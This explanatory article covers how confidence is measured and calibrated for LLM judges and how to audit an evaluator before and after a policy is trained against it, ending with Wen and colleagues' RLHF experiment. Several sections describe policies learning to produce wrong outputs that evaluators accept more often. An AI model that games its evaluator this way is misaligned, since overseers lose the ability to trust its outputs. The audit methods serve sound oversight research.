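Researchers can only ask human evaluators how sure they are. With a model evaluator, they can also read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible verdicts, repeat the judgement and count how often the verdict stays the same, or estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. These four methods can give very different estimates of the same model's confidence.

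### Getting a confidence from a model

The simplest method is to have the model write its confidence as a number. Tian and colleagues gave the model a question and two answers, and it returned its choice, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation. This works with any model that can follow instructions. But the number is generated text, so it can depend on how the prompt is worded, and weak models don't always produce one. Afrin and Shihab couldn't read a number from 21% of one small judge's replies, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the failure rate between 2% and 11%.

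Token probabilities avoid this problem. A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens, and it computes a score for every token that could come next. If the possible verdicts are A and B, with scores *l*_A and *l*_B, the probability of A is:

*p*(A) = e^(*l*_A) / (e^(*l*_A) + e^(*l*_B))

The larger of the token probabilities *p*(A) and *p*(B) is the model's confidence in its verdict. Many companies don't give users these probabilities. They can also be nearly useless when a judge reasons at length first, perhaps because the reasoning has already settled the verdict. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested a confidence measure of this kind on seven judges that reason before their verdicts. Its AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5.

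Training a model to be an assistant also makes its token probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions. The trained versions, used in the normal chat format, were more accurate, but their average ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.06 before training.

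A judge's measured confidence also depends on how many verdicts it can choose from. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of the verdict token for six general-purpose judges. It averaged 0.80 when the judges compared two answers and 0.65 when they graded one answer from 0 to 9. Some of this gap arises because a judge can split its probability between neighboring grades, such as 6 and 7, that both mean the answer is fairly good.

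Tian and colleagues measured agreement among ten repeated judgements, which needs no access to token scores. But ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence score of 100%. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) looked at questions that a model got consistently wrong, with no right answer in any run. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, agreement between runs couldn't reliably separate these questions from ones the model got right. The model's written confidence separated them better than chance.

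The last method is a probe, a simple formula that turns a judge's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) into a probability that its verdict is right. Fitting the probe requires access to the activations and a large set of verdicts with gold labels. If the developer retrains the judge, the probe may need refitting.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues tested the first three methods on JudgeBench's 350 answer pairs. They asked all 14 models for a written confidence and got token probabilities from eight of them. Here are nine of the models, with accuracy from the written-confidence runs.

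| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, written | ECE, ten judgements | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 0.31 | 0.15 | – |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
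| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The more accurate judges have lower calibration error (ECE), but this doesn't mean they are better at assessing their own reliability. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, which seems likely, adding a judge's accuracy and ECE gives its average stated confidence. By that estimate, all nine judges averaged between 82% and 95% confidence, while their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. They stated similar confidence regardless of their accuracy, so the gap was smaller for the more accurate judges.

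Accuracies of 20% and 27% are strange for a choice between two answers, since guessing would give 50%. The paper doesn't explain them. The scoring may count a judge as wrong if its choice changes when the two answers swap places, which would lower the accuracy of a judge that usually picks whichever answer comes first. These low accuracies raise the weakest judges' calibration errors. If Mistral-Nemo had been right half the time with the same confidence, its ECE would have been about 0.44 instead of 0.74.

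Repeating the judgement made calibration much worse for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's figures imply an average agreement of about 98% across runs, but it was wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Repetition greatly improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Llama. Both write out long reasoning before they answer, so separate runs may have more chances to reach different conclusions. But Qwen3 and o3-mini also reason first, and repetition didn't improve their calibration.

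Tian and colleagues also gave one model the other judges' verdicts and explanations and asked it for a final decision. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06. A majority vote of the judges had an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.11. However, Qwen3 was the best of 12 models tried on the same 350 pairs, so its result is probably slightly overstated. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the other judges' opinions than without them, and GPT-4o was wrong in 112 of the 118 cases where it overruled the majority.

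### What a probe adds

In December 2025, Radharapu and colleagues at Meta published a study of a linear probe, which they fitted to activations from a middle layer of the judge, at the last token of its reply, by minimising the Brier score. They prompted the judge to express its uncertainty in words before giving a verdict, so the probe could also use any hedging in the text. They trained the probe on a collection of about 10,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and about 13,000 pairs with objectively correct answers, known as PPE Correctness.

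The table gives the ECE for two judges, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe's training data included other examples from PPE Correctness but none from JudgeBench or RewardBench. RewardBench is an easier set that consists largely of chat.

| Judge and test set | Written confidence | Agreement with the majority of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
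| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On the two harder sets, the probe cut the error of written confidence by roughly half or more, using about a tenth of the computation needed for ten judgements. On RewardBench it did worse than written confidence with both judges. The judges are right more often there, so their usual high confidence is close to their accuracy and the probe's lower confidence is too low. The worst case was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, whose ECE on RewardBench was 0.007 with written confidence and 0.190 with the probe.

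The probe improved calibration much more than discrimination, the ability to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the Llama 70B judge's AUROC was 0.580 with written confidence and 0.581 with the probe, while the Qwen judge's rose from 0.69 to 0.71. So for the Llama judge, the probe mostly lowered inflated confidence scores.

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that an underconfident probe suits medical, legal or financial work, where accepting a wrong output has serious consequences. Their results partly support this, since the verdicts with the highest probe confidence were more accurate than those with the highest written confidence. But fewer verdicts had the highest probe confidence, so people would have more left to check.

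### Newer models

Most calibration studies of 2026 models measure their confidence in their own answers, which isn't quite the same as judging. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 unpublished four-option questions three times and write a probability for each answer. The questions were split equally among physical situations, calculations, requests for a particular word from a well-known text, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

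| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Calibration has improved quickly in some model families. Claude Sonnet's score fell from 0.251 in version 4 to 0.183 in version 4.5 and 0.145 in version 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst of all 15, even though it is one of the newer models.

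The two best models scored about the same as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Their lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between their own runs, and one volunteer is a weak human baseline. The scores also depend on the mix of questions, because a quarter of them are unknowable and a model can score decently on those just by recognising that it is guessing. An evaluator has to notice a mistake in an answer that looks right, which may be harder.

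Overconfidence was much larger on research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's forecasts with its results on 87 conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average forecast chance of success was 62%, but it solved only 9 of them, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 5% of the conjectures it had rated at 50–59% and three of the eight it had rated at 80–89%, so the forecasts could help a mathematician choose which problems to try first.

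### A model's own answers

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models the same multiple-choice answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and measured the models' confidence in three ways.

| Confidence measure | Extra confidence in "own" answer, average of six models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
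|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 16 points | 8 points |
| Written percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" corresponds to the verbal scale for the six open models, where the average difference was 26.8 percentage points. Individual models varied widely on that scale: Qwen3 30B added 46 points to its own answers, and Llama 3.1 70B added less than 3. The effect was usually smaller on other tasks, averaging 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

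The researchers presented all four options in turn as each model's own answer, including ones it would have rejected, so the experiment measures the effect of presentation. The wording of the question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". Since only one option can be correct, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from the user.

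Pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence reduced the average expected calibration error on the verbal scale by 0.26. A separate judge normally receives outputs this way already, so the extra error mainly affects systems that ask a model to check its own work within the same conversation.

A judge might also favour outputs from related models. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B had an average confidence of 0.95 when grading answers from the smaller Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.65 across all six judges. They suggest that shared training data makes the answers look familiar. But all the answers came from Llama 2 7B, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger model would have been less confident about answers from other families.

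### Judging a stronger model

Evaluators have more trouble judging a policy that is better at the task than they are. The fall in specificity that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and each then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the right answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model.

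The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one error, so the stronger model's mistakes didn't come from a separate, harder set. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, and their similarity might explain some of the fall, but it can't explain all of it, because nearly all the judges rejected fewer errors from stronger models in all three subjects.

Zhou and colleagues looked at the solutions to find out why. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A judge that checks whether each step follows from the last can easily accept such a solution.

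Difficult problems cause a different error. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were given, so when they got a hard problem wrong, they rejected correct solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study, judges rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Stronger judges did better on problems of medium difficulty but not much better on hard ones, where balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%.

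The study recorded verdicts but not confidence, but its false-positive rates can be used to illustrate how calibration could change. Suppose half of 400 outputs are correct and an evaluator always accepts 95% of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate was 32% on the weaker model's solutions. At that rate, the evaluator accepts 190 correct outputs and 64 wrong ones, so 75% of the outputs it accepts are correct. The false-positive rate was 83% on the stronger model's solutions. At that rate, the evaluator accepts 166 wrong outputs, and the correct share falls to 53%. If its stated confidence stays the same, its overconfidence in accepted outputs grows by about 21 points.

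A stronger policy is usually right more often, though, which can hide the problem. If 360 of the 400 outputs are correct, the evaluator with the 83% false-positive rate accepts 342 correct outputs and about 33 wrong ones, so 91% of what it accepts is correct. An auditor who tracked only the calibration curve of accepted outputs would see an evaluator that looked better calibrated than before, or even underconfident, and wouldn't notice that it missed most of the errors.

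### Recalibration

Anyone with some labelled outputs can correct an evaluator's ratings without changing the evaluator. The two standard methods work with log-odds, where logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) for a rating *s*, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*:

new rating = σ(logit(*s*) / *T*)

A *T* above 1 moves every rating towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 makes ratings more extreme. Platt scaling has two parameters:

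new rating = σ(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*)

Here *a* plays the same role as 1/*T*, and *b* moves all the ratings up or down, which helps if an evaluator is too generous overall. The blood-cell study used the same curve to describe its participants. The usual way to choose the parameters is to minimise log loss on the labelled outputs.

For the invented evaluator with the five-level scale, the best *T* is about 1.64. Ratings of 90% become 79%, which is closer to the 70% that are correct. But 70% becomes 63% and 10% becomes 21%, both of which were already accurate. The Brier score improves from 0.210 to 0.204, while ECE gets slightly worse, from 0.06 to 0.07. Platt scaling couldn't fully correct this evaluator's ratings either. With a positive *a*, both methods keep different ratings different and in the same order, so neither can lower 90% to 70% while leaving 70% unchanged, and neither changes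 AUROC.

The correction may also fail on a new task. In an audit published in September 2026, Afrin and Shihab took corrections fitted on one task and applied them to another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. The eight tasks included school mathematics, programming and summarisation. The main part covers 448 transfers with eight small judges of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

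| Method | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Temperature | 24 from the old task | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 0.09 |

The paper's summary compares the harm rate in the first row, 0.34, with the rate in the last, 0.09, but those rows differ in both the method and the source of the labels. New labels reduced the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling. Platt scaling must estimate more parameters from very few labels. In about a fifth of the fits to an old task, *a* was close to zero, so the "corrected" judge gave almost every output the same rating.

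The evidence is also more limited than it appears from the count of 448 transfers. A correction fitted on the new task doesn't depend on the old one, so the last two rows are based on only 64 distinct combinations of judge and task. A harm rate of 0.09 is about 6 of those combinations. Each test set had only 24 outputs. The 95% interval is 0 to 0.24 for the 0.09 harm rate and 0.18 to 0.48 for the harm rate of Platt scaling with old labels. The broad pattern held when a different model wrote the answers, with harm rates of 0.05 for temperature scaling with new labels and 0.24 for Platt scaling with old labels.

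Stronger judges gave better ratings before correction, so a bad correction could do more damage. For four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling with old labels worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the audit, started with a Brier score of 0.232, against an average of 0.414 for the small judges. Using old labels worsened its score by 0.052, while using sixteen new ones improved it by the same amount and did no harm on any task.

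Teams sometimes use the difference in accuracy between two tasks to guess whether a correction will carry over from one to the other. In the main audit, this difference correlated at 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, and at 0.09 when the second model wrote the answers. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

A correction that improves the Brier score can still lead to worse decisions if the acceptance threshold isn't adjusted. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted outputs rated 50% or more and set aside the rest, where the penalty for setting aside an output was half the penalty for an error. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks pushed many ratings below 50%, so the share of outputs accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

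## Comparing an evaluator before and after a model is trained against it

A team that measures or recalibrates an evaluator assumes that later outputs will resemble the ones the team has already labelled. Training a policy against the evaluator makes that assumption unreliable, because the policy changes in whatever way raises its ratings. To find out how much the evaluator's errors have changed, an auditor has to test the same evaluator on outputs from before and after training.

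A high false-positive rate after training doesn't show that training caused it, since the rate may have been just as high beforehand. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which faulty tests in the programming benchmark MBPP rewarded some wrong programs during training, but the amount of undeserved reward did not grow over 800 steps.

### The protocol

The auditor first freezes the evaluator, which for a model means keeping the same weights, prompt and acceptance threshold. Wang set each judge's threshold before training, at the level where it accepted 80% of correct answers, and applied that threshold to every later answer. If developers update the evaluator during training, the auditor needs a saved copy of the original. Human evaluators may learn or get tired, so the same people should judge both policies' outputs over the same period.

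Both policies then answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings, and neither policy should have seen the prompts before. After 50 training steps, one of Wang's policies had gained 23 percentage points in accuracy when it sampled its answers at random, but only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance, when it always chose the most likely next token. An auditor who sampled the two policies differently could easily mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of training.

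The evaluators shouldn't know which policy wrote an output. Wen and colleagues hid this from their participants and never showed anyone the same question twice, because people might find a question easier to judge the second time.

Gold labels for both sets must come from a source that played no part in the training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or a reward. Where no key exists, a stronger panel can judge the same outputs at each checkpoint, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Labels also need to be checked separately for each policy, because training can change the format of answers and cause the program that reads them to misread them. Wang checked 300 answers that the judges had accepted but that had been marked wrong using the key, and found 17 labelling errors, 12 of them from a single pairing of policy and judge.

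Teams often save many versions of a policy during training and keep the one that scores best. Part of its lead is luck, so the auditor should test it on prompts that had no role in choosing it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured gains, *h*² is the share of their variance that is real, and *κ* is the number of standard deviations by which the best candidate exceeds the average, about 1.54 for ten candidates. If the measured gains of ten versions have a standard deviation of 4 points and half their variance is noise, the winner looks about 3 points better than it is. Reusing the same selection set over several rounds can increase this overestimate.

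### The worked example after training

Suppose a team trains a policy against the evaluator with the five-level scale. Half of the policy's 400 outputs are still correct, and the evaluator rates those as before, but it now gives the wrong outputs higher ratings.

| Confidence | Correct outputs, before and after | Wrong outputs before | Wrong outputs after | Share correct before | Share correct after |
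|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 36 | 70 | 70% | 55% |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 40 | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 24 | 56 | 36 | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 6 | 54 | 24 | 10% | 20% |

The evaluator now accepts 110 of the 200 wrong outputs, so its false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 55%. At 90% confidence the rate has nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%. An output rated 90% is now slightly less likely to be correct than one rated 70%.

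After the model is trained against the evaluator, the evaluator's ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.19 and its AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.58. Its Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by rating every output 50%. About half of that increase comes from worse calibration and half from lost discrimination, which relabelling can't repair.

The team would see none of this in the approval rate, which has risen from 50% to 62.5%. If the team corrects that figure with the error rates it measured before training, it will report that (0.625 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 81%, of outputs are correct, when the true share is still 50%. The error is the rise in the false-positive rate times the share of wrong outputs, divided by the old *J*, which is 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 31 points. With the new error rates, the same formula gives the right answer, but *J* has fallen to 0.15, so any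 estimate from a real sample would be very imprecise.

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in a judge's *J* between two models, with an interval, before using one set of error rates for both. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing them. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a judge's *J* was 0.12 lower for one model than for the other, and the interval just included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but correcting with shared error rates made one look 9 points less accurate than the other (interval 3 to 16).

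### A changed base rate

A calibration curve can also get worse when wrong outputs are no more convincing than before, as with the hard-easy effect. Suppose the evaluator behaves as it did originally, but only 100 of the 400 outputs are correct, perhaps because the new prompts are harder or training has damaged the policy.

| Confidence | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
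| 90% | 42 | 54 | 44% |
| 70% | 28 | 36 | 44% |
| 50% | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| 30% | 12 | 84 | 13% |
| 10% | 3 | 81 | 4% |

This curve is further from the diagonal than the one after training, but the false-positive rate and AUROC are the same as at the start.

| | Original | More convincing errors | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 62.5% | 40% |
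| ECE | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The gap between approval and accuracy distinguishes the two cases no better than ECE does. It is 12.5 points with the more convincing errors and 15 points with the lower base rate. Zhou shows, by rearranging the formula for the approval rate, that the gap can grow because the false-positive rate rises or because there are more wrong outputs for the evaluator to accept.

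Bayes' rule separates the same two causes at each point on the curve. Let *π* be the base rate, *s* the share of correct outputs that get a particular rating, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that get it. Then:

share correct at that rating = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The evaluator gives 90% confidence to 42% of correct outputs (*s*) and originally gave it to 18% of incorrect ones (*f*). If half of all outputs are correct (*π* = 50%), then 70% of the outputs given 90% confidence are correct. Lowering *π* to 25% reduces that accuracy to 44%. Keeping *π* at 50% and raising *f* to 35%, as training did in the first case, reduces it to 55%.

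To remove the effect of the base rate, the auditor can reweight the outputs from after training. If the base rate was *π*₀ before training and *π*₁ after, each correct output counts as *π*₀/*π*₁ outputs and each wrong one as (1 − *π*₀)/(1 − *π*₁). In the case with the lower base rate, correct outputs count double and wrong ones count two-thirds. The 42 correct and 54 wrong outputs rated 90% become 84 and 36, and reweighting restores the whole original curve. In the case with more convincing errors, every weight is 1, so reweighting leaves the worsened curve unchanged.

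Reweighting matters most when training has also made the policy more accurate, because a higher base rate of correct outputs can hide how much worse the evaluator has become. If 300 of the 400 outputs were now correct and the wrong ones were as convincing as in the first case, 78% of the outputs rated 90% would be correct, up from 70% before training. After reweighting, the figure would again be 55%.

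The new base rate has to come from gold labels. Some methods estimate it from the ratings alone, by finding the mix of old correct and old wrong outputs that best matches the new ratings. For the policy with more convincing errors, this gives 81% correct, the same false answer as before. Nobody could detect the mistake from the ratings, because a policy that really was 81% correct would be expected to get 150, 100, 60, 60 and 30 outputs at the five levels, from 90% down, and this one got 154, 96, 60, 60 and 30.

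Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no method can guarantee good calibration on new data without either new labels or an assumption about how correctness relates to the ratings. They construct two situations that look identical until someone checks the answers, and any method must have a calibration error of at least 0.25 in one of them. When they simulated a change in the base rate alone, reweighting with the true rates improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173. When they instead changed how ratings related to correctness, reweighting made no difference.

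### Two kinds of output with the same rating

An evaluator can be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated on every kind of output. Suppose it gives both worked solutions and confident summaries an 80% chance of being correct, when 95% of the solutions and 65% of the summaries are correct. If the model produces equal numbers of each, 80% of all the outputs are correct, so the calibration curve shows no error.

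Worked solutions and summaries earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the policy towards worked solutions. If summaries are easier to produce, the policy may come to produce more of them. Once they make up 90% of the outputs rated 80%, the share correct at that rating is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65%, or 68%. The evaluator is now overconfident by 12 points, even though it hasn't changed and neither kind of output has become less accurate.

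*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) sets out when selection leaves a calibrated score calibrated. One sufficient condition is that selection depends only on the score and on chance unrelated to correctness. Keeping a random half of the outputs rated 80%, or throwing out everything rated below 70%, therefore does no harm. The other is that the score already takes account of everything the selection uses. If neither holds, the error among the outputs that remain can be calculated for each rating:

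share correct − stated confidence = Cov(*R*, *A*) / share kept

*R* is 1 for a correct output or 0 for a wrong one, minus the stated confidence. *A* is 1 if the output is kept and 0 if not, and Cov is the covariance of *R* and *A* among outputs with that rating. If a selection from 450 summaries and 450 worked solutions keeps all the summaries and only 50 of the solutions, the covariance is −0.067 and 56% of the outputs are kept. Dividing the covariance by the share kept gives −0.12, the same 12 points.

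Training doesn't pick from a fixed pool of outputs, but it too can favour features that don't affect the rating. Best-of-*n* selection, in which a system generates several answers to a problem and keeps the one with the highest rating, is closer to the formula. But an answer's chance of being kept also depends on the other answers' scores, which carry information about the problem. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tests thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted outputs below a set limit. For one probe, best-of-*n* selection raised that error rate from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit, counting only trials in which any output was accepted. Setting the threshold on outputs chosen in the same way restored the guarantee. However, with 32 candidates per problem, the method then accepted at most 0.5% of outputs on average in three of the four main tests.

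An auditor who knows about the two kinds can reweight the outputs from before training. Counting each summary as 1.8 outputs and each worked solution as 0.2 predicts the new figure of 68% without any new labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that such weighting gives the right result if outputs of each kind are correct as often in the new data as in the old, and the old data contain every kind that appears in the new. In a simulation they designed to require reweighting, it cut the Brier score of a recalibrated judge from 0.324 to 0.256. On real transfers between tasks it brought no improvement, because the old and new texts had almost nothing in common.

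Better still, the evaluator could give 95% to worked solutions and 65% to summaries in the first place. A score that is calibrated within many groups, as well as overall, is called multicalibrated. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), such a score can stay calibrated under a class of changes in the mix of cases. This protects only against changes that the chosen groups can describe, so the evaluator could still give too high a score to a policy that learns to make a new kind of convincing error.

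### Questions that both policies get wrong

A better policy solves the easy problems first, so its remaining errors are on harder problems, where evaluators may miss more errors. The false-positive rate can then rise even if training has not made any individual error more convincing. Wen and colleagues therefore compared false-positive rates only on questions that both policies had answered wrongly.

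The restriction keeps the questions the same, but it leaves out some of what training changed. In the worked example, each policy got 200 of the 400 outputs wrong. Suppose both fail on the same 150 questions, and each also fails on 50 that the other gets right.

| Wrong outputs | Accepted from the initial policy | Accepted from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 questions both get wrong | 51 (34%) | 75 (50%) |
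| 50 questions only one gets wrong | 9 (18%) | 35 (70%) |
| All 200 | 60 (30%) | 110 (55%) |

On the shared questions, the false-positive rate rises by 16 points. The full rise is 25 points because training also replaced 50 errors that were easy to spot with 50 that were not. Comparing only the shared questions leaves out every case where training turned a correct answer into a convincing wrong one. An auditor should report both the 16-point rise, which measures the change on a fixed set of questions, and the 25-point rise, which is what users would experience.

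Wen and colleagues sampled 200 questions on which the two policies were both right or both wrong, and only 50 on which they differed. This gave them more shared errors to compare, but the raw sample doesn't reflect ordinary performance. If the policies differed on 40% of all questions, for example, those 50 would be only 20% of the sample, so each would have to count double. The researchers reweighted their results for approval, correctness and overall error in this way.

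### A control trained on correctness

Even a clean before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the evaluator's reward caused the change, because any further training might make outputs longer or tidier, and so more convincing. A control policy trained in the same way from the same initial model, but with the gold label as its reward, helps separate the effect of the evaluator's reward from that of further training. If the evaluator's false-positive rate rose from 30% to 38% on the control's outputs, 17 of the 25 percentage points in the worked example would be specific to training against the evaluator.

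Wen and colleagues, Wang, and Zhou all trained controls of this kind, which also help show whether the training itself works. Wang's larger policy became more accurate when rewarded for correct answers but showed no detectable improvement when rewarded by judges, which suggests the judges were the problem. The smaller policy made no clear gain with either reward, so its lack of progress under the judges can't be blamed on them.

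A control can differ from the trained policy in more than the accuracy of its reward. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the control's reward depended only on choosing the right answer, so it did not encourage good explanations. Evaluators found the explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure. A low false-positive rate for that control is partly a result of poor explanations, and it may understate how convincing a policy's errors could be when it is trained on correctness.

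### How many outputs, evaluators and training runs

For two independent groups of wrong outputs with false-positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 30% to 55% takes about 60 wrong outputs per policy, while detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370. If 90% of a policy's outputs are correct, finding 1,370 wrong outputs means labelling about 13,700 outputs from each policy. With the 200 wrong outputs per policy in the worked example, the auditor could reliably detect a rise of about 13 percentage points or more.

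If the same model evaluator judges both policies, testing them on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Only questions where the evaluator's verdict changes provide evidence of a difference. If both policies answer every question wrongly and the verdicts differ on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point rise in the evaluator's acceptance rate takes about 630 questions.

Human judgements are not independent, because some people accept far more outputs than others. If the lenient evaluators judged most of the trained policy's outputs, the false-positive rate would rise even if training had no effect. Each person should therefore judge outputs from both policies. The auditor can then calculate the change in each person's rate and test whether the average change differs from zero. Wen and colleagues did this with their evaluators' overall error rates.

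This makes the number of people as important as the number of judgements. If the 400 judgements in each round were independent, the 25-point rise would have a 95% interval of about 16 to 34 points. If they instead came from ten people whose individual changes averaged 25 points, with a standard deviation of 25, the interval would be about 7 to 43 points. Having each person judge more outputs would narrow this interval only by measuring each person's change more precisely. It would not remove real differences between people.

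Results also vary between training runs. Wang trained the smaller control policy twice, changing only the random seed. One run lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other gained 5.2. Even a large audit of a single trained policy covers only one run, so repeated runs are needed to show how much the result depends on chance.

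## The human experiment of 2024 and the dispute over it

The experiment by Wen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the best-known test of whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. People judged the model's outputs from before and after training, and they accepted far more of the wrong outputs produced after training. In 2026, three researchers who had tried to build on the experiment reported serious flaws in its training setup. They didn't challenge the human judgements, but they doubt that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

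### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, the policy answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy picked one and argued for it. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs for APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. A program was correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

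Both models had 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024. The researchers first trained Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate study, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate reference solutions. They then trained both models further with reinforcement learning, using two rewards for the questions and one for the programs.

| Setup | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | A reward model trained on 38,716 human choices between chatbot answers, from Chatbot Arena |
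| Questions, task-specific reward | A reward model trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments, collected by Khan and colleagues |
| Programming | Whether the program passes the two simplest tests for its problem |

No set of human judgements was large enough to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they built a reward that imitated this habit. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests. The reward is a fixed rule, so the programming setup isn't RLHF in the strict sense.

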